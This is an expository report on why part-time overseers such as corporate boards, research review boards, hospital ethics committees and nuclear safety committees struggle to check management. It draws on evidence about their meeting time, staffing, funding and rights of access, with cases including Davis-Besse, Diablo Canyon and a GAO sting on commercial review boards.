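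A company could address the pay problem by compensating members for extra hours. The worry about directors taking over is weaker for a body with a narrow job, since a research review board that meets every week still has no say in how a laboratory spends its money. Members who meet more often also hear urgent news sooner.

Adding members gives a board more total hours for reading but no more time for discussion. It may also make the discussion worse, because more people want to speak and each feels less responsible for the result. *The Silent Majority*, a study of review board meetings at eight leading American medical centers, found that the chair and the assigned readers contributed a lot to discussions and other members contributed little. The researchers suggested that smaller boards might do the work just as well.

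If they are right, large boards waste a lot of time. The 20 members in the example together spend 1,000 hours a year in meetings, and some of those hours could go to reading. But silent members still vote, and some may be quiet only because they haven't had time to read the file. Shrinking the board would then remove people who might have spotted something if they had been better prepared.

### Committees and panels

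Splitting a board into panels lets it hold two discussions at once. Research institutions can do this fairly easily because one study seldom depends on another, so a panel can decide a case without consulting the rest. In the survey by Bell and colleagues, 15% of administrators oversaw two to six review boards. However, separate boards may judge similar cases differently, and dividing the work too finely can leave members with little practice, as with the low-volume hospital boards.

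Companies find it harder to split the work, because a committee's findings often matter to the whole business. The software supplier SolarWinds had made a board committee responsible for cybersecurity before hackers used its products to reach sensitive government information. Shareholders who sued the directors showed that the committee had not raised cybersecurity with the full board in the two years before the breach became a crisis. Requiring committees to report certain problems would reduce the risk that the full board never discusses them, but each report would take up some of the time the committee was meant to save.

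### Triage

The board in the example could sort its 600 decisions by risk instead of treating them all the same. Suppose a routine decision needs one reader for half an hour and one minute of discussion. With the same members and hours, the board could give about 250 decisions the full two readers and ten minutes of discussion, and give the other 350 the shorter review. This works as long as no more than about four in ten decisions need close attention.

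The federal inspectors made a similar recommendation in 1998. They argued that boards should concentrate on the riskiest research because full yearly reviews of every study produced a lot of paperwork but little protection. Federal rules have since limited the yearly requirement to riskier studies.

Triage can miss dangerous proposals because someone has to sort the decisions before anyone has read them closely. A dangerous proposal that looks routine will get half an hour from one reader. If management does the sorting, it can also mark the decisions it cares about most as routine. An overseer can guard against this by setting the criteria in advance and fully reviewing a random sample of the routine files. In the example, checking 20 of them would take about 70 extra hours of reading, so the board would have to give up full review of about 20 other decisions.

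Overseers may also be reluctant to use the shortcuts they have. Bell and colleagues found that many review boards routinely gave low-risk research a stricter review than the rules required. The share ranged from 25% to 77%, depending on the type of research and the board's caseload. Some boards may have had good reasons, but the stricter reviews took time that could have gone to riskier studies.

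Shapira and colleagues would reduce boards' workload by having regulators tell companies what results to achieve instead of requiring boards to deal with particular subjects. A company could then decide, for example, whether its directors or a specialist manager should handle cybersecurity. This makes sense where a regulator can measure the result and punish a company that falls short. It is riskier for a new technology whose failures are rare or hard to measure, because the board may never consider the subject unless the law requires it.

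### AI-assisted reading

AI tools can shorten the reading. A current model can go through a 600-page file in minutes, compare it with earlier files and suggest questions for management. One director whom Shapira and colleagues interviewed already used language models to learn about unfamiliar legal issues before a meeting. If such a tool cut the reading in the example from two hours to one without losing anything important, the board's existing members could do the necessary reading for all 600 decisions.

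Shapira and colleagues compare AI to extra lanes on a highway that leads to a crowded toll booth, since directors' discussions would still last only five minutes. They also expect AI systems that monitor a company's records to produce a steady stream of warnings for directors to review. Directors who discussed every warning would have no time for anything else, but if they ignored one that proved correct, shareholders could use it against them in court. Directors could set the system to report only the most serious problems, but they might then have to defend that choice as well. The researchers do not test these predictions about how boards will behave.

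The outcome probably depends on how a board uses the tool. Software that sorts warnings and groups related ones might shorten the agenda instead of lengthening it. But a summary can omit the one paragraph that matters, and a member who reads only the summary can't tell. Members could check for omissions by comparing a few summaries with the full files.

A tool that reads faster also can't recover what management has left out of the file. It might detect a gap in the test numbering or a result that conflicts with last quarter's papers, but it could find the missing tests only with access to the engineers' own records.

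## Staff and money of the overseer's own

Part-time members seldom have time to search an engineering team's records, but they can employ someone to do it. If a committee's five members each give 100 hours a year, they have 500 hours in total, and meetings take up many of those. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so hiring one gives the committee five times as many hours as before. The employee is also there on ordinary working days, when managers make most of the choices that later appear in a file.

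### What staff do

Staff can help members choose what to ask for. When an engineering team leaves tests out of its file, an employee who reads the team's test plans every week will know about the missing ones and can request them before the meeting.

Staff can also read raw material, such as test logs and complaints, and write their own short summary. Members can then compare it with management's summary of the same decision and spend the meeting on the points where the two differ.

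Much of the work is follow-up. Managers often promise at a meeting to fix a fault or run another test, and three months later the members may have forgotten. An employee can list these promises, check whether managers have kept them and call the chair about any that are overdue. The employee can also tell new members what their predecessors asked for and why.

Members with staff still get most of their information secondhand. The staff choose what to pass on, so they gain some of the real authority that management had. This is usually an improvement, because an analyst who works for a safety committee has little to gain from a launch. But the analyst may exaggerate small problems to justify the job, or pass on so much detail that nobody reads it. Members can reduce these risks by reading a few original records and asking managers to respond to the staff's findings.

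### Staff on loan from management

Many organizations lend their overseers a secretary or an analyst instead of giving them money to hire one. This is cheap, and an insider knows where the documents are and which engineer to call. Colleagues may also talk more freely to someone they know.

Management still controls the career of an insider who works for the overseers. Suppose an analyst helps a safety committee for a year and then returns to the product team. The analyst's next boss may be the person whose test results the committee is questioning. Even an honest analyst might soften a finding or leave out a doubtful one. The committee's members would probably not notice, because they would rely on the analyst to tell them what the records contain. They would again depend on management for information, but would feel better informed than before.

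A useful test of whether staff really work for an overseer is who can dismiss them, set their pay and decide their next job. If the overseer does all three, it matters little whose payroll they are on. Borrowing staff from the organization is safer if they have a fixed term of several years, a salary that management can't change and a promised job afterwards in a department that the overseer doesn't check.

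### Ethics committees in US hospitals

The best national figures on what overseers do with very little staff come from hospitals. Most hospital ethics committees run a consultation service, in which the committee, a small team or a single consultant advises on a patient's case. The advice is binding only in a few places, such as Texas.

Fox, Danis and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals*, drew a random sample of 600 general hospitals, oversampled large ones, and weighted the answers to represent the whole country. In 2017 and 2018, they questioned the person most involved in ethics work at each of the 462 hospitals that took part. Many of the questions came from a survey in 1999 and 2000, so the results of the two surveys can be compared.

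Most hospitals had an ethics consultation service, but few used it much. The median service handled three cases a year, the same as in the earlier survey, and 14% of services had handled none. Consultations nationwide nearly doubled, from about 35,000 to 68,000 a year, but almost all the growth was in hospitals with at least 400 beds. The number of people doing the work fell slightly, from about 29,000 to 27,000. Only 8% had a degree or fellowship in bioethics, and about 41% had learned the work without formal supervision.

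A lack of formal access does not explain the low numbers. Every active service let anyone involved in a case request a consultation, and only 2.4% required the attending physician's permission first. In 93% of hospitals, the consultants often or always read the patient's medical record. Most company directors have far less access to their company's raw records. But a consultation still happens only if someone knows the service exists and decides to call it, and a consultant is free to answer.

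Few hospitals have a formal process for evaluating their ethics consultation service using data on its consultations, and the share that do fell from 28.0% to 19.1%. The share was zero among hospitals with fewer than 100 beds and 51% among major teaching hospitals. Some of these processes were fairly weak. Of the hospitals that described theirs, a quarter relied entirely on members discussing their own past cases, and only 14% mentioned a review by an outside ethics expert.

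### How little paid time they have

*Health care ethics programs in U.S. Hospitals* (Danis, Fox and colleagues, 2021) used the same survey to examine staffing. The average ethics program had 11 people, but eight of them spent less than an hour a week on it. In the median hospital, all the staff together spent nine hours a week on the program. About 6% of hospitals had someone working on ethics full time.

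In 71.1% of the hospitals surveyed, nobody received pay specifically for ethics work, and 83.0% provided no paid staff time for it. Most people who do this work are doctors, nurses or other salaried employees, so they may still be paid for those hours. But the hours are taken from another job, and the supervisor of that job may want them back. In *Data on Ethics Programs Fill Knowledge Gap* (2021), a trade-press report on the survey, Danis called the lack of dedicated funding surprising.

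The pay figures are less reliable than the rest. Many respondents skipped those questions, and the researchers threw out some implausible answers, such as one from a hospital that reported 42 people each giving at least 20 hours a week. Before they removed those answers, the share of hospitals that paid nobody was 61.6%.

Health Care Ethics USA's *The Clinical Ethics Consultation Benchmarking Collaborative Initial Findings* (2024) shows similar scarcity in a separate set of data, which 330 hospitals volunteered for 2021. Their ethics consultation services had the equivalent of 66 full-time staff in total, or one for every five hospitals, and carried out 9,759 consultations, about one for every 285 admissions. Of the services at academic medical centers, 93% had funding, compared with 15% at community hospitals.

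The next table combines the median number of consultations from Fox and colleagues with the average paid time from Danis and colleagues. Paid time of 1.0 means one full-time salary.

| Beds | Consultations a year, 1999–2000 | Consultations a year, 2017–18 | Paid ethics staff, 2017–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100–199 | 3 | 4 | 0.1 |
| 200–299 | 6 | 6 | 0.1 |
| 300–399 | 10 | 14 | 0.1 |
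| 400–499 | 12 | 26.5 | 0.7 |
| 500 or more | 15 | 32 | 1.0 |

Both consultations and paid time rise sharply once a hospital reaches 400 beds. Yet only 32% of respondents at the largest hospitals thought their service's funding was sufficient, compared with 71% at the smallest, where the typical service saw one case a year. People who get almost no cases may not notice that they lack the staff to handle more, so asking an overseer whether it has enough money is a poor way to find out.

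### Do staff bring in cases?

In *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals: Determinants of Consultation Volume*, Fox and Duke (2021) used regression to separate the factors that predict the number of consultations. Large, urban and teaching hospitals had more, mainly because they had more ethics staff. The number of full-time staff was the most important factor. Volume was also higher where a single consultant handled a larger share of cases and where the respondent's main role had the word "ethics" in it. They concluded that ethics consultation is "supply-sensitive", meaning that how much people use it depends on how much is available.

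One survey can't prove that conclusion. A hospital might hire an ethicist because it already has a backlog of requests. Or its leaders might care about ethics, and so fund the service and encourage doctors to use it. In either case, the regression would show staff and consultations rising together even if hiring another person brought in no new cases.

Changes over time give a better idea of whether staff or cases came first. At North York General Hospital in Toronto, a full-time ethicist handled 131 consultations in 2017, according to Relias Media's *Data Tell the Story of Ethics' Increasing Workload*. After the hospital cut the post to half time, consultations fell for two years, then later recovered to 102. The fall came after the cut, which fits the idea that staff bring in cases. But this is one hospital with no comparison, and half the staff time eventually supported more than three-quarters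 as many cases.

Two Texas hospitals show how staff might attract cases. Ethics consultations at Houston Methodist rose from 120 in 2011 to 450 in 2013, and those at Baylor St. Luke's from about 20 in 2017 to 150 a year. An administrator attributed both increases to a campaign in which ethicists attended unit meetings, joined ward rounds and explained what they did. A volunteer who gives the service less than an hour a week couldn't do much of this outreach.

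Volunteers can sometimes supply the hours instead of paid staff. *Ethicists May Face Cuts in FTEs, Less Protected Ethics Time* (Kusterbeck, 2024) describes an all-volunteer service at Boulder Community Health that handles about five consultations a month, twenty times the national median. Most of its nine members are retired hospital employees with special training. The service has tried several times to pay current staff for some of the work, but they could never free up enough time in a day or week for a complicated case. The retirees have that time, and they don't have a boss at the hospital to worry about.

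Researchers have found a similar pattern in children's hospitals. *Making More Protected Time for Clinical Ethics Work* draws on a study by Weaver and colleagues that linked the number of consultations to protected time for ethics work but found no significant link with the number of consultants. This makes sense if many consultants with no time for the work are less useful than one who has time for it.

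Staffing therefore probably causes some of the difference in use, though nobody has measured how much. It is harder to say whether more consultations lead to better decisions. *It's Worth What You Can Sell It for* (Wasserman, Brummett and Navin, 2023) cites studies in which patients who had a consultation spent fewer days in the hospital but were no more likely to die. This suggests that consultations change some decisions, perhaps by helping families and doctors agree sooner about treatment that isn't working. But many of the studies are nearly two decades old, and fair comparisons are difficult because doctors ask for consultations in unusual cases.

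### When management controls the budget

When hospitals had paid ethics staff, the hospital or its parent company funded them in about 96% of cases. The senior person responsible for the ethics program was usually the chief executive, chief medical officer or chief nursing officer. Ethics consultants therefore often answer to the same executives as the doctors and nurses whose decisions they review.

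Good relations with those executives don't guarantee a program's survival. Kusterbeck reports on a hospital that shut down an ethics program dating from the 1990s. The program had two full-time ethicists and a coordinator, and handled more than 400 consultations a year. The ethicists had worked closely with hospital leaders and kept figures showing how they supported the hospital's goals. One of them, Sarah Russe, later said she didn't know of anything they could have done differently. The hospital was short of money, and no rule required it to keep the ethicists.

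The need to defend a budget can also influence which results staff emphasize. Consultants who want to impress a finance department will point to shorter hospital stays, but the ethicist Horner notes in *Making More Protected Time for Clinical Ethics Work* that the most ethical course is sometimes to keep a patient longer. An overseer whose funding depends on savings has a reason to prefer the cheaper option.

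As a middle course, a hospital can release an employee from part of another job to work as an ethicist. Twelve of the ethicists whom Wasserman and colleagues surveyed had this arrangement, which covered 30% of their time on average. It gives the ethicist a definite claim on those hours, but the hospital can still take them back. A budget fixed for several years would offer more protection, especially if only the hospital's board of directors could cut it.

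### Review boards that work for a fee

Independent research review boards address the shortage of time by paying their members. Nearly all of these boards were for-profit businesses when the HHS Office of Inspector General studied them in 1998. Their income comes from the drug companies and other sponsors whose study plans they review and can reject.

The 11 independent boards that the inspectors interviewed said they decided on a new study in about 11 days on average, while the academic medical centers that the inspectors visited took about 37 days. Independent boards hired members on the understanding that they would be regularly available, and one board met four times a week, which few volunteer university boards could match. The comparison may slightly overstate the independent boards' advantage in speed, because some of them said that their drug-company clients sent in well-prepared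 plans that needed few changes.

More recent figures show a similar gap. Among the few boards GAO interviewed for its 2023 report, two independent boards took about 3 weeks to reach final approval, and two at research institutions took about 18 weeks. Some of the extra time at universities may go to improving a study's design or to a separate scientific review.

A second advantage of commercial boards is their independence from the researchers. Members seldom know the investigator, and their careers don't depend on the hospital's research income. University boards also have financial conflicts. GAO cites a 2015 survey in which a quarter of academic board members with conflicts had voted on studies those conflicts affected.

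Commercial boards raise concern because they need repeat business. Suppose a board charges $5,000 per study, whatever it decides, and one sponsor sends it 20 studies a year. If rejecting a study raises the chance that the sponsor leaves by 10 percentage points, the rejection costs the board an expected $10,000 in fees over the next year, twice what it earned from the review. Approving a bad study also carries risks for the board, such as lawsuits and action by regulators, but these come later, if at all.

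A sponsor could also take a rejected study to another board without mentioning the first board. Some independent boards told the inspectors they wanted a federal rule requiring sponsors to disclose earlier reviews. The inspectors had not studied how well the independent boards were protecting research subjects.

### Ownership and federal inspection

GAO found that independent boards made up only 2% of US boards, but their share of reviews of investigational drug research rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. The pandemic may have exaggerated the end of that rise by halting work at universities. Two private-equity-owned companies, WCG and Advarra, carried out about 92% of the independent boards' reviews in 2021, or roughly 44% of all the drug research reviews in GAO's data.

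The experts GAO interviewed disagreed about the effects of investor ownership. Investors' money has paid for better training and more staff, and has pushed other boards to hire experienced people. But most of the experts worried that owners who want profit and speed might pay less attention to possible harm. Market concentration could also help or hurt. A very large company can better afford to lose a client, but its managers may still compete hard with their one big rival.

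Boards have rules to keep business interests out of their reviews. Five of the six independent boards in GAO's sample barred people in business operations from serving as members. Some also forbade members to own shares in the company or kept investors from seeing the studies. These rules are sensible, but some experts told GAO there was no evidence yet that they led to more ethical decisions or better protection.

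Federal inspections are only a light check on boards. From 2010 to 2021, the Food and Drug Administration carried out about 133 inspections a year and reached roughly 13% of the organizations that run boards. The Office for Human Research Protections, which oversees research that the health department funds, averaged about seven a year. It defended the low number by saying that its inspections go deeper and cover dozens of studies. At that pace, it would need more than 200 years to inspect every board it oversees. Both agencies checked whether boards followed the rules, but neither had assessed how well the boards protected people. The health department agreed with the Government Accountability Office's recommendation to look for ways to measure this.

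### The device that didn't exist

GAO had already shown what a weak review can miss. In *Human Subjects Research*, Kutz (2009) told Congress about an undercover test in which investigators invented a medical device company, a researcher with forged credentials and a device for women recovering from surgery. The device resembled several of the FDA's published examples of significant-risk devices. The investigators wrote a deliberately vague plan to test it on people and sent the plan to three independent boards by e-mail and fax.

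One board unanimously approved the plan after minor edits. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely told the board that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale, and nobody there checked, although a search of the agency's online database would have shown no clearance. The other two boards asked questions that the investigators couldn't answer. One wanted to see results from the animal tests mentioned in the plan. A member of the other called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

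All three boards worked for fees, so payment alone can't explain why only one of them failed. The test also doesn't show that commercial boards are worse than university boards, because GAO didn't send the plan to any university. The investigators picked boards that asked for relatively little paperwork at the start, so one failure in three can't be used to estimate how often commercial boards fail.

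The board that approved the plan was Coast IRB, in Colorado. In ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials*, the company said it had trusted the system because of its members' professional credentials. But even a distinguished physician may accept the claims on a form if nobody has the job of checking them. A clerk could have found the false claim online in a few minutes.

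According to data presented at the congressional hearing covered in PharmaTimes' *IRB system flaws exposed at US Congressional hearing*, Coast had rejected one of 356 proposals in five years. A low rejection rate is by itself weak evidence of poor review, since boards often require changes instead of refusing. Coast's approval of the fictitious device is stronger evidence, because that plan deserved to be rejected. Coast agreed to stop reviewing new studies of products that the FDA regulates, and later closed.

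The investigators also set up a fake review board with no medical expertise and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company applied to the board to add a clinic to a trial of invasive surgery.

Requiring sponsors to disclose earlier reviews would make it harder to shop for a lenient board. As a stronger remedy, sponsors could pay into a common fund, and a public body, rather than the sponsor, could assign each study to a qualified board. California does something similar at Diablo Canyon, where electricity customers pay for the state-appointed safety committee. Such a system might be slower, and boards would have less reason to improve their service, so the public body would need another way to measure quality.

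### An office for company directors

Company directors usually have paid advisers for accounting but little independent help with the company's operations. Gilson and Gordon (2019), in *Board 3.0*, describe directors as "thinly informed", with the stock price as their main source of information outside management. The price may help directors judge a sales strategy, but it is almost no help in judging the chance of a rare accident.

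They use JPMorgan Chase to show how far boards have fallen behind. Between 1976 and 2017, the bank and its predecessors grew from fewer than 10,000 employees to more than 250,000, while the number of directors fell from 24 to about 12. In the episode known as the "London Whale", the bank lost $6.2 billion on trades meant to reduce its risk.

Gilson and Gordon propose adding a few specialist directors to an ordinary board. These directors would form a committee to review the company's strategy and performance. A permanent "strategic analysis office" would do research for them, and they could also hire outside consultants. The directors would be in mid-career, serve limited terms and be paid mostly in company stock over the long term. Gilson and Gordon acknowledge that this would be expensive and sometimes cause friction with managers, so they would let each company decide whether it was worthwhile.

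The model comes from private equity firms, which buy companies and put their own people on the boards. These boards rarely have more than six members and can meet weekly. The directors can call on the firm's analysts, who have access to the company's information. Senior staff and analysts together may spend thousands of hours a year monitoring one company. Gilson and Gordon regard the success of experienced private equity firms as evidence that the approach works.

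Private equity returns are fairly weak evidence about the value of staff, because the analysts' contribution can't be separated from the effects of the many other differences between these boards and ordinary ones. The directors have a lot of their own money at stake and can easily dismiss the chief executive. Private equity firms have also profited from debt and tax advantages, although Gilson and Gordon argue that these have become less important.

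A safety committee would also need to change the design. Directors who hold a lot of stock want the company to be valuable, which usually means avoiding disasters but can also mean releasing a risky product before a competitor does. If the product went wrong, people outside the company might bear most of the harm. The committee could have the research office but pay its members a fixed fee that reflects the hours they work instead of giving them stock.

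The law professors Kobi Kastiel and Yaron Nili had made a related proposal in *Captured Boards* (2017). They suggested giving independent directors a "board suite", an office inside the company that would supply them with their own information and analysis. This would address the shortage of staff more directly, without requiring a new kind of director. The office's success would depend on whether the directors or the managers controlled its hiring and budget. If managers did, its staff would be in much the same position as an analyst on loan.

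### Audit committees' right to spend

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act lets the audit committee of a listed company's board hire lawyers and other advisers when it thinks it needs them. The company has to pay, and the committee decides how much funding is appropriate. A chief executive therefore can't block an investigation of the accounts by refusing to pay for it. Most of the hospital ethics programs that Danis and colleagues surveyed had no comparable protection.

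The right is most useful where a profession already exists to do the checking. Auditors have common standards, and a committee that distrusts one accounting firm can hire another. Gilson and Gordon observe that boards had less success when they copied this approach for executive pay, by having a committee review the work of outside consultants. A new technical field may have few qualified advisers, and most of them may hope to work for the company later.

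The effect of the spending right is hard to measure. It arrived at about the same time as the requirement for fully independent audit committees, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. Comparing committees that hire many advisers with those that hire few wouldn't isolate the effect either, because committees tend to hire lawyers after something has gone wrong. A company could learn more by giving a dedicated analyst to each of several randomly chosen committees for two years, then comparing how often committees with and without one asked for missing evidence or changed a decision.

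Temporary advisers also can't fully replace permanent staff. A committee has to suspect a problem before it hires someone to investigate, and a consultant hired for six weeks won't notice that a test has been quietly dropped from the schedule.

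## Rights to inspect sites, records and raw data

An overseer's staff can check management's account only against another source, such as the site, its records or the people who work there. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, the operator's own review board met routinely while acid ate through the top of the reactor. At Diablo Canyon in California, state officials appoint a safety committee that visits the plant several times a year. Both bodies could only advise, so they differed mainly in what they could find out.

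### The cavity at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the reactor vessel head, the steel lid of the vessel that holds the fuel. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) attributes the cavity to boric acid in cooling water that leaked from cracked tubes passing through the lid. The acid had probably been corroding the steel for several years. At the cavity, all that remained of the six-inch-thick lid was a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick, which had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had then failed, the fuel would probably have melted. The plant stayed shut for two years. The regulator fined the operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, more than $5 million, according to the NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*.

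One of many warning signs was that rust and boric acid clogged the filters on the radiation monitors inside the containment building. Workers normally changed the filters once a month, but at times they had to do it every day or two. FENOC's *Management and Human Performance Root Causes* (2002), a set of slides on the company's own investigation, includes a timeline of how people at the plant explained the clogging. In July 1999, the review board heard that the plant would soon be able to run longer between cleanings because the level of Magnaflux, a product containing iron powder that inspectors use to find cracks in metal, was falling. The company had blamed Magnaflux for the rust. Four months later, an independent laboratory found that the particles probably came from a steam leak.

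The board could have tested the Magnaflux explanation without special expertise. If the explanation was right, the cleanings and filter changes should have become less frequent, and a one-page log of their dates would have settled the question within a few months.

The managers who gave such explanations may well have believed them. The investigators found that managers rarely entered the containment building, and that senior managers' bonuses rewarded production more than safety. They also examined 22 reports of faults recorded by employees. Engineers had treated the faults as minor and dealt with the symptoms, and nobody had considered the reports together. The investigators conducted more than 120 interviews and read about 700 documents. A part-time board couldn't do that much work, but an analyst who read the fault reports every week might have noticed that leaks, rust and clogged filters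 kept coming up.

### Too busy for visitors

At a public meeting in August 2002, FENOC's chief operating officer, Lew Myers, said that companies don't usually bring review boards in to watch work such as boric acid inspections, "because you're too busy with outage", according to the NRC's transcript. An outage is a shutdown for refueling and repairs. A thorough inspection of the tubes in the lid requires such a shutdown, so the board stayed away when its members could have seen the evidence themselves.

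During an outage, managers decide which repairs can wait. Keeping visitors out at that time is still understandable, since they need escorts and every extra day costs money. Myers said the company was considering bringing some members in during outages, and he didn't think many other companies did so.

FENOC's in-house checkers had easier access to the plant than the board did, but they also failed to catch the problem. In about 1999, quality assurance staff warned senior managers that the plant investigated its faults poorly and that the same problems kept returning. Myers admitted that the managers had done little about it. In 2000, quality assurance reported that workers had cleaned the lid thoroughly. Myers said the reviewer had obviously never gone to look. A fault report from the same year described large boron deposits that had flowed like lava through openings around the lid, so reading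 that report, even without a visit, would have cast doubt on the claim that the lid was clean.

The plant also had an independent safety engineering group, made up of its own employees. Shortly before the 2000 outage, managers asked the group whether they could delay a change to the structure around the lid by two outages. The change would have made the lid easier to inspect and clean. According to one of FENOC's investigators, the engineers seemed uneasy and asked whether the work could be done sooner, but they agreed that it didn't have to be done right away. Their concern was justified, but they deferred to the managers they worked for. John Grobe, the NRC official who chaired the meeting, observed that even this group had focused on production.

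### Inspectors who saw the evidence

Even the NRC's inspectors at the plant, who had independent access, missed the danger. GAO found that they knew about the clogged air monitors and the boric acid on the lid. During the 2000 outage, one inspector was shown an image of the lid covered in rust and acid. The inspectors didn't realize how serious this was, so they did not fully report it to colleagues who might have realized it. The NRC also considered FENOC a good performer, so it carried out fewer inspections and asked fewer questions.

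Retired plant executives often sit on nuclear review boards, and one of them might have recognized the danger in that image if the board had received it.

In August 2001, after another plant found cracked tubes, the NRC asked plants like Davis-Besse to inspect theirs by December 31 or explain why it was safe to wait. FENOC asked to wait until the end of March and offered evidence that the reactor was safe. The NRC had the power to order a shutdown and had drafted an order, but it agreed to let the plant run until mid-February. GAO's consultants found serious flaws in the risk estimate behind that decision. Neither the NRC nor FENOC knew about the cavity when they negotiated the date.

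After the discovery, FENOC hired Darrell Eisenhut, a former NRC official, to assess the review board. At the August meeting, Myers said only that the company would probably make some changes as a result. A status report by the NRC (2004) lists an evaluation of the board, probably Eisenhut's, dated two days before that meeting. The NRC found that FENOC's assessments as a group were thorough enough to guide the company's corrections.

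FENOC had already given a member of the review board, John B. Martin, a part in its first investigation. FENOC's *Root Cause Analysis Report* lists him as one of two people who assessed management's decisions. Martin would have known the company well, but an outsider was in a better position to ask why the board had missed the problem.

### The committee at Diablo Canyon

The Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee grew out of a 1988 settlement over how much customers would pay for the plant's electricity. According to *Resolution E-5460* (2026), a California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decision on candidates for the committee, its three members serve staggered three-year terms. The governor, the state attorney general and the chair of the California Energy Commission each appoint one member from a list drawn up by the CPUC president, who can propose up to three new candidates as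 well as the current member. An official who disliked the committee's findings could therefore replace only one member, and only when that member's term ended.

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which owns the plant, has no say in the appointments. The committee's rules limit members' income and gifts from the company and their investments in it. They also exclude anyone who has testified or intervened for or against PG&E in licensing or CPUC cases about the plant. This rule keeps out the company's allies, but also some of the people who know most about the plant's weaknesses.

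Members receive an annual retainer of $10,800 plus $270 an hour for meetings. The retainer in effect pays for the first 40 hours of other committee work each year at the same rate, and members get $270 for each additional hour. A member who spends 60 hours in meetings and 200 hours on other work in a year would earn $70,200. Three such members would cost about $211,000, before expenses and consultants' fees. The CPUC originally set the rates to match what PG&E paid for comparable services.

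Paying members by the hour avoids one problem with company boards, where directors on a fixed fee earn nothing for an extra meeting. It could also encourage members to look into things that don't matter much, but this risk is smaller when they have demanding jobs elsewhere. For example, Per Peterson, whose seventh term ended in June 2026, is a professor at Berkeley and a part-time executive at Kairos Power, which is developing a new kind of reactor.

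Most of the committee's 2026–27 budget comes from a charge on electricity bills that customers can't avoid by switching suppliers. State law requires the CPUC to ensure that the committee has enough money to attract qualified experts while the plant runs beyond its original closing date. PG&E therefore can't weaken the committee by cutting its budget, as a hospital can do to its ethics program.

### Visits, documents and recommendations

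*California § 712.1*, a section of the California Public Utilities Code, gives the committee the right to examine the plant every year and to make additional visits. The section doesn't mention a right to see documents, although it leaves other details of the committee's work to the CPUC's decisions. The committee can only make recommendations. It sends its findings each year to the governor, the legislature, federal and state regulators and PG&E. PG&E can reject the committee's advice, but it must respond every year and send its response to the same government bodies.

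*Report on Fact-Finding Meeting with DCPP* (Budnitz, Wardell and McWhorter, 2023) describes one of the committee's visits, made over three days in March 2023 by Robert Budnitz, a member, and two consultants, Wardell and McWhorter. They covered 12 subjects, including earthquake safety, maintenance and the power supply to the plant's switchyards. They met a senior executive and the engineers responsible for particular systems, including radiation monitoring, which the committee had been following because parts of it failed often. A similar team visiting Davis-Besse in 1999 might have met the engineer whose filters kept clogging.

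The team also discussed an emergency exercise from September 2022. Committee representatives had watched it and concluded that staff handled it properly. PG&E's own review also rated it satisfactory overall, but found several mistakes that the observers' conclusions hadn't mentioned. Operators had misread a procedure step and pumped water into a damaged steam generator for about a minute. Staff should have estimated the radiation dose outside the plant within 15 minutes of having the necessary readings, but produced their first estimate about 90 minutes after the first signs of a release. Observers can't watch every room at once, and in this case the plant's records revealed more than the visit did.

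Three days is also very little time for a plant that carries out more than 12,000 kinds of preventive maintenance. PG&E had let some of this work lapse or become less frequent when it expected to close the plant in 2025. By March 2023, its staff had returned about 200 maintenance tasks to their original schedules and considered some 560 possible projects and concerns. Budnitz and colleagues judged that the review was going well, but they relied largely on PG&E's account of it.

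The committee made no recommendations on any of the first six subjects in its report. This could mean that the plant was doing well, or that engineers fixed small problems as soon as someone asked about them, so it is hard to measure the committee's influence by counting recommendations. But when the state considered keeping the plant open past 2025, the law required the CPUC to review the committee's reports and then consider whether earthquake safety upgrades and delayed maintenance would cost too much.

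### Public meetings and local critics

The committee usually holds three public meetings a year. KCBX's *A public meeting in Avila Beach will focus on Diablo Canyon and safety*, a local radio report on a February 2026 meeting, quotes the committee's lawyer, Robert Rathie, as saying that many of its investigations began with members of the public who came to meetings. At that meeting, PG&E was due to discuss a leak in one of its water heaters, and the committee was to finish with a report on the status of its recommendations.

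The meetings also help opponents of the plant. Mothers for Peace's *Report on Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee* describes how members of this local group attend to learn about recent problems, such as leaking pipes and failed pumps. A private review board gives outsiders no such chance to discover a problem and press the company to fix it.

Local critics have objected more to the choice of members than to the committee itself. Peterson had served for about 21 years in total by June 2026, and Budnitz served for 18. Mothers for Peace argued in a letter to the CPUC that members should be replaced regularly because years of contact with PG&E's employees could weaken their independence. The Alliance for Nuclear Responsibility complained that no member since 2008 had worked as a plant operator. Both groups supported Michael Quinn, a consultant who had held a senior reactor operator's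 license. The CPUC sent both Quinn's and Peterson's names to the governor.

Budnitz wrote in support of Peterson and called him completely impartial. Long service has advantages for a part-time body. The 2023 team returned to a safety system the committee had last reviewed in 2013 and a program for aging equipment last reviewed in 2009. Peterson and Budnitz had been members for both earlier reviews, so they could compare PG&E's current account with its earlier ones. But a visitor who has heard the same engineers' explanations for 20 years may stop questioning them. Staggered terms, with a limit of perhaps three each, would bring in new people while preserving some of that memory, and consultants could provide the rest.

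### Committees that see the data first

In a blinded trial, a data monitoring committee sees results that the sponsor usually does not, a kind of access that neither nuclear body had. An independent statistician holds the code that links each patient to a group, and prepares tables for the committee that compare the groups. The committee usually meets in two parts. The sponsor can attend an open session on practical matters such as recruitment, but only the committee and the statistician attend the closed session on the results.

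Suppose 40 of a trial's 2,000 patients have died. The sponsor can see only the overall death rate of 2%, which might be normal for the disease. The committee can see that 28 of the deaths were among the 1,000 patients on the new drug and 12 were among the 1,000 on the placebo. While the trial runs, the overseer knows more than management about the most important question, which is the reverse of the usual situation.

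On March 22, 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79% effective against symptomatic illness in a trial of more than 32,000 people, most of them in the United States. The figure was based on 141 cases recorded up to February 17. The trial's monitoring committee had seen later results, and that same day it wrote to the company and two US government agencies. In the letter, which newspapers soon obtained, the committee put the vaccine's effectiveness at 69% to 74% and complained that AstraZeneca had released the most favorable data instead of the most recent and complete.

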